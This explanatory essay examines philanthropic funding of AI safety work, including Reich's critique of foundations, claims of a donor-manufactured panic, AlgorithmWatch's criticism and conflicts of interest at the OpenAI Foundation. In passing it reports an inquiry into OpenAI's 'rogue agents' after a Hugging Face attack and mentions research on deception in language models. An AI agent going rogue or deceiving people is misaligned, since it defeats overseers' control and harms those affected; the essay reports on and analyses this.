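Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argued more broadly in his 2018 book *Just Giving* that large foundations let rich people turn private wealth into public power. Dissatisfied customers can leave a company and voters can remove a government, but neither can do much about a foundation whose work they dislike. Taxpayers also contribute, through tax breaks for giving. If a donor deducts a $100 gift and pays tax at 35%, the government loses $35 in revenue, yet the donor alone decides what the $100 is for. Many foundations are also set up to last forever, so a donor's wishes can outlive the conditions that made them sensible.

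Tuna sees the same freedom as a strength. She told Stanford PACS that governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses have to answer to shareholders, while philanthropists face fewer such constraints and so can take risks.

Reich, who didn't want to abolish foundations, thought their best justification is that they can pay for long-run experiments in social policy. Politicians think about the next election and companies about the next few quarters, but a foundation can wait decades to learn whether an idea works. If it does, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it.

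Some AI safety grants fit this defence well. Donors can pay researchers to develop a test for dangerous abilities, and a government can examine the results before requiring companies to use it. Grants for lobbying fit it poorly, because a group that lobbies for a law may be right but isn't running an experiment. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's funding supports policy advocacy and even lobbying, and Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among Jaan Tallinn's priorities. Lobbyists do have to persuade elected politicians, however, a check that funders of private research don't face.

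Reich's defence assumes that the public will have time to see the results. Donors who expect transformative AI within a few years can't wait decades for them, and if they succeed in preventing a catastrophe, nobody will be able to tell. Reich's objection to perpetual foundations applies less to Moskovitz and Tuna, who want to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they can, than to the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake could last indefinitely at its present rate of spending.

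In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient called building safeguards for AI "a really natural role for philanthropy", arguing that governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also said that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to keep their staff.

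The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives Berger some support. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Without the donors who fund both groups, OpenAI might have had few qualified outsiders to invite. But the public had no say in who investigated, and donors can't give investigators a legal right to inspect.

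Donors also help train the people who work for governments and companies. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger wrote that graduates of the MATS fellowship are a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes. This can be both a success, as Coefficient sees it, and a way for a private donor to influence how officials think, as a critic might see it. A government that wants independent advice would do well to hire from several traditions and pay enough to keep its staff.

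Company funds raise the same question of who decides. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported in October 2026 that AI companies had not settled who would choose the beneficiaries of their planned giving or how open they would be about it. Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving, although the company can still lobby with its other money.

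### The charge of a manufactured panic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that support strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She estimated that they had spent more than $1 billion and, according to Fortune, named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor.

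Successive estimates of the total have grown. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", put it at half a billion dollars since 2014. Such totals are plausible, but they depend on what the author counts. For example, Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed before paying many of the grants it had promised. Adding Manifund's figures for 2025 and 2026 would give $2.4 billion, but more than three-quarters of that is what funders expected to give in 2026. A total that mixes past grants with projections can't show how much the donors have already spent on influencing the public.

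Most of the money pays for work other than publicity campaigns. Much of Coefficient's funding goes to security, fieldbuilding and technical safety work, such as research on deception in language models.

But some donors do pay for persuasion. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute pays people to make online content about AI safety, and in September 2026 it prioritized topics such as the industry's "race-to-replace" and the risk of losing control. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI that discloses the connection in its reporting. Readers should know about such funding, and Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right to draw attention to it.

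The money doesn't show that people's distrust is artificial. WTOP describes communities worried about electricity bills, lawsuits that blame chatbots for mental health crises, and doubts about the use of AI in war. People could have these concerns without any influence from donors who fear extinction. Campos and Schiff also link the rise in public concern to the release of ChatGPT and to highly visible failures such as leaked data and offensive answers. To show that the donors caused the distrust, Sacks would need evidence that people who saw the campaigns changed their minds, or that distrust grew mainly where the donors spent money. The source of a warning is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Tobacco companies and their critics both paid for research on smoking, and the research findings settled the dispute, not who funded them.

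### Whether present harms lose out

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, makes almost the opposite complaint. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the group argues that talk of extinction helps AI companies by distracting politicians from harms such as biased software. It describes a politician who repeated the warning about extinction, praised the companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and then pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

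The argument is more convincing about company executives than about donors. An executive who warns of a distant danger may look responsible without changing today's products. The speed limits and liability laws that Tallinn supports would burden every AI company, including safe ones. Still, donors who want attention for catastrophic risks can't fully control how politicians use that attention.

Donors often reply that they also help people in need today. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures had committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria. This is a good answer to the charge that they neglect the poor, but it doesn't address AlgorithmWatch's criticism, because preventing malaria doesn't help someone who was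 refused a loan by a biased program.

The OpenAI Foundation funds work on some present harms, including AI's effects on jobs and young people, but this is where its conflict of interest is greatest. A study it paid for might find that chatbots harm teenagers' mental health, and people suing OpenAI could use that finding in court. The Foundation could protect such research by giving the money to an independent body that chooses the projects and guarantees researchers' right to publish.

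### What ordinary foundations share

Most of these criticisms could also be made of ordinary foundations. Research on a rare disease may depend on one donor, and education reformers can be as like-minded as AI safety researchers. Reich wrote about foundations in general. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, quoted by Boston 25 News, warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed that success in business had taught them how to give. Donors who pay for campaigns on housing or school choice can also be accused of manufacturing public opinion.

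Conflicts of interest are also common in ordinary philanthropy, where some foundations control companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and also funds medical research. But public regulators evaluate the company's drugs and can block their sale. AI companies face no comparable system, so a foundation that controls one bears more of the responsibility for restraining it.

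AI donors also face fewer checks on their mistakes. If a foundation backs a bad school reform, parents can complain and researchers can compare test scores. The future people an AI safety grant is meant to help can't object to it, and there is no comparable measure of whether it worked. Without this feedback, a donor's financial interests and friendships can influence the decision more easily, and a dominant funder's errors are harder to correct.

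AI's critics are also unusual in depending on fortunes made from AI. Many AI safety groups expect to grow when AI companies prosper, whereas an anti-smoking charity doesn't normally expect to grow when tobacco shares rise. The Next Web points out that a crash could cut the budget for auditing AI just when the case for auditing it grew stronger. Funders could reduce this dependence by setting money aside now for independent scrutiny, managed by people who own no AI shares and have no say in the companies.
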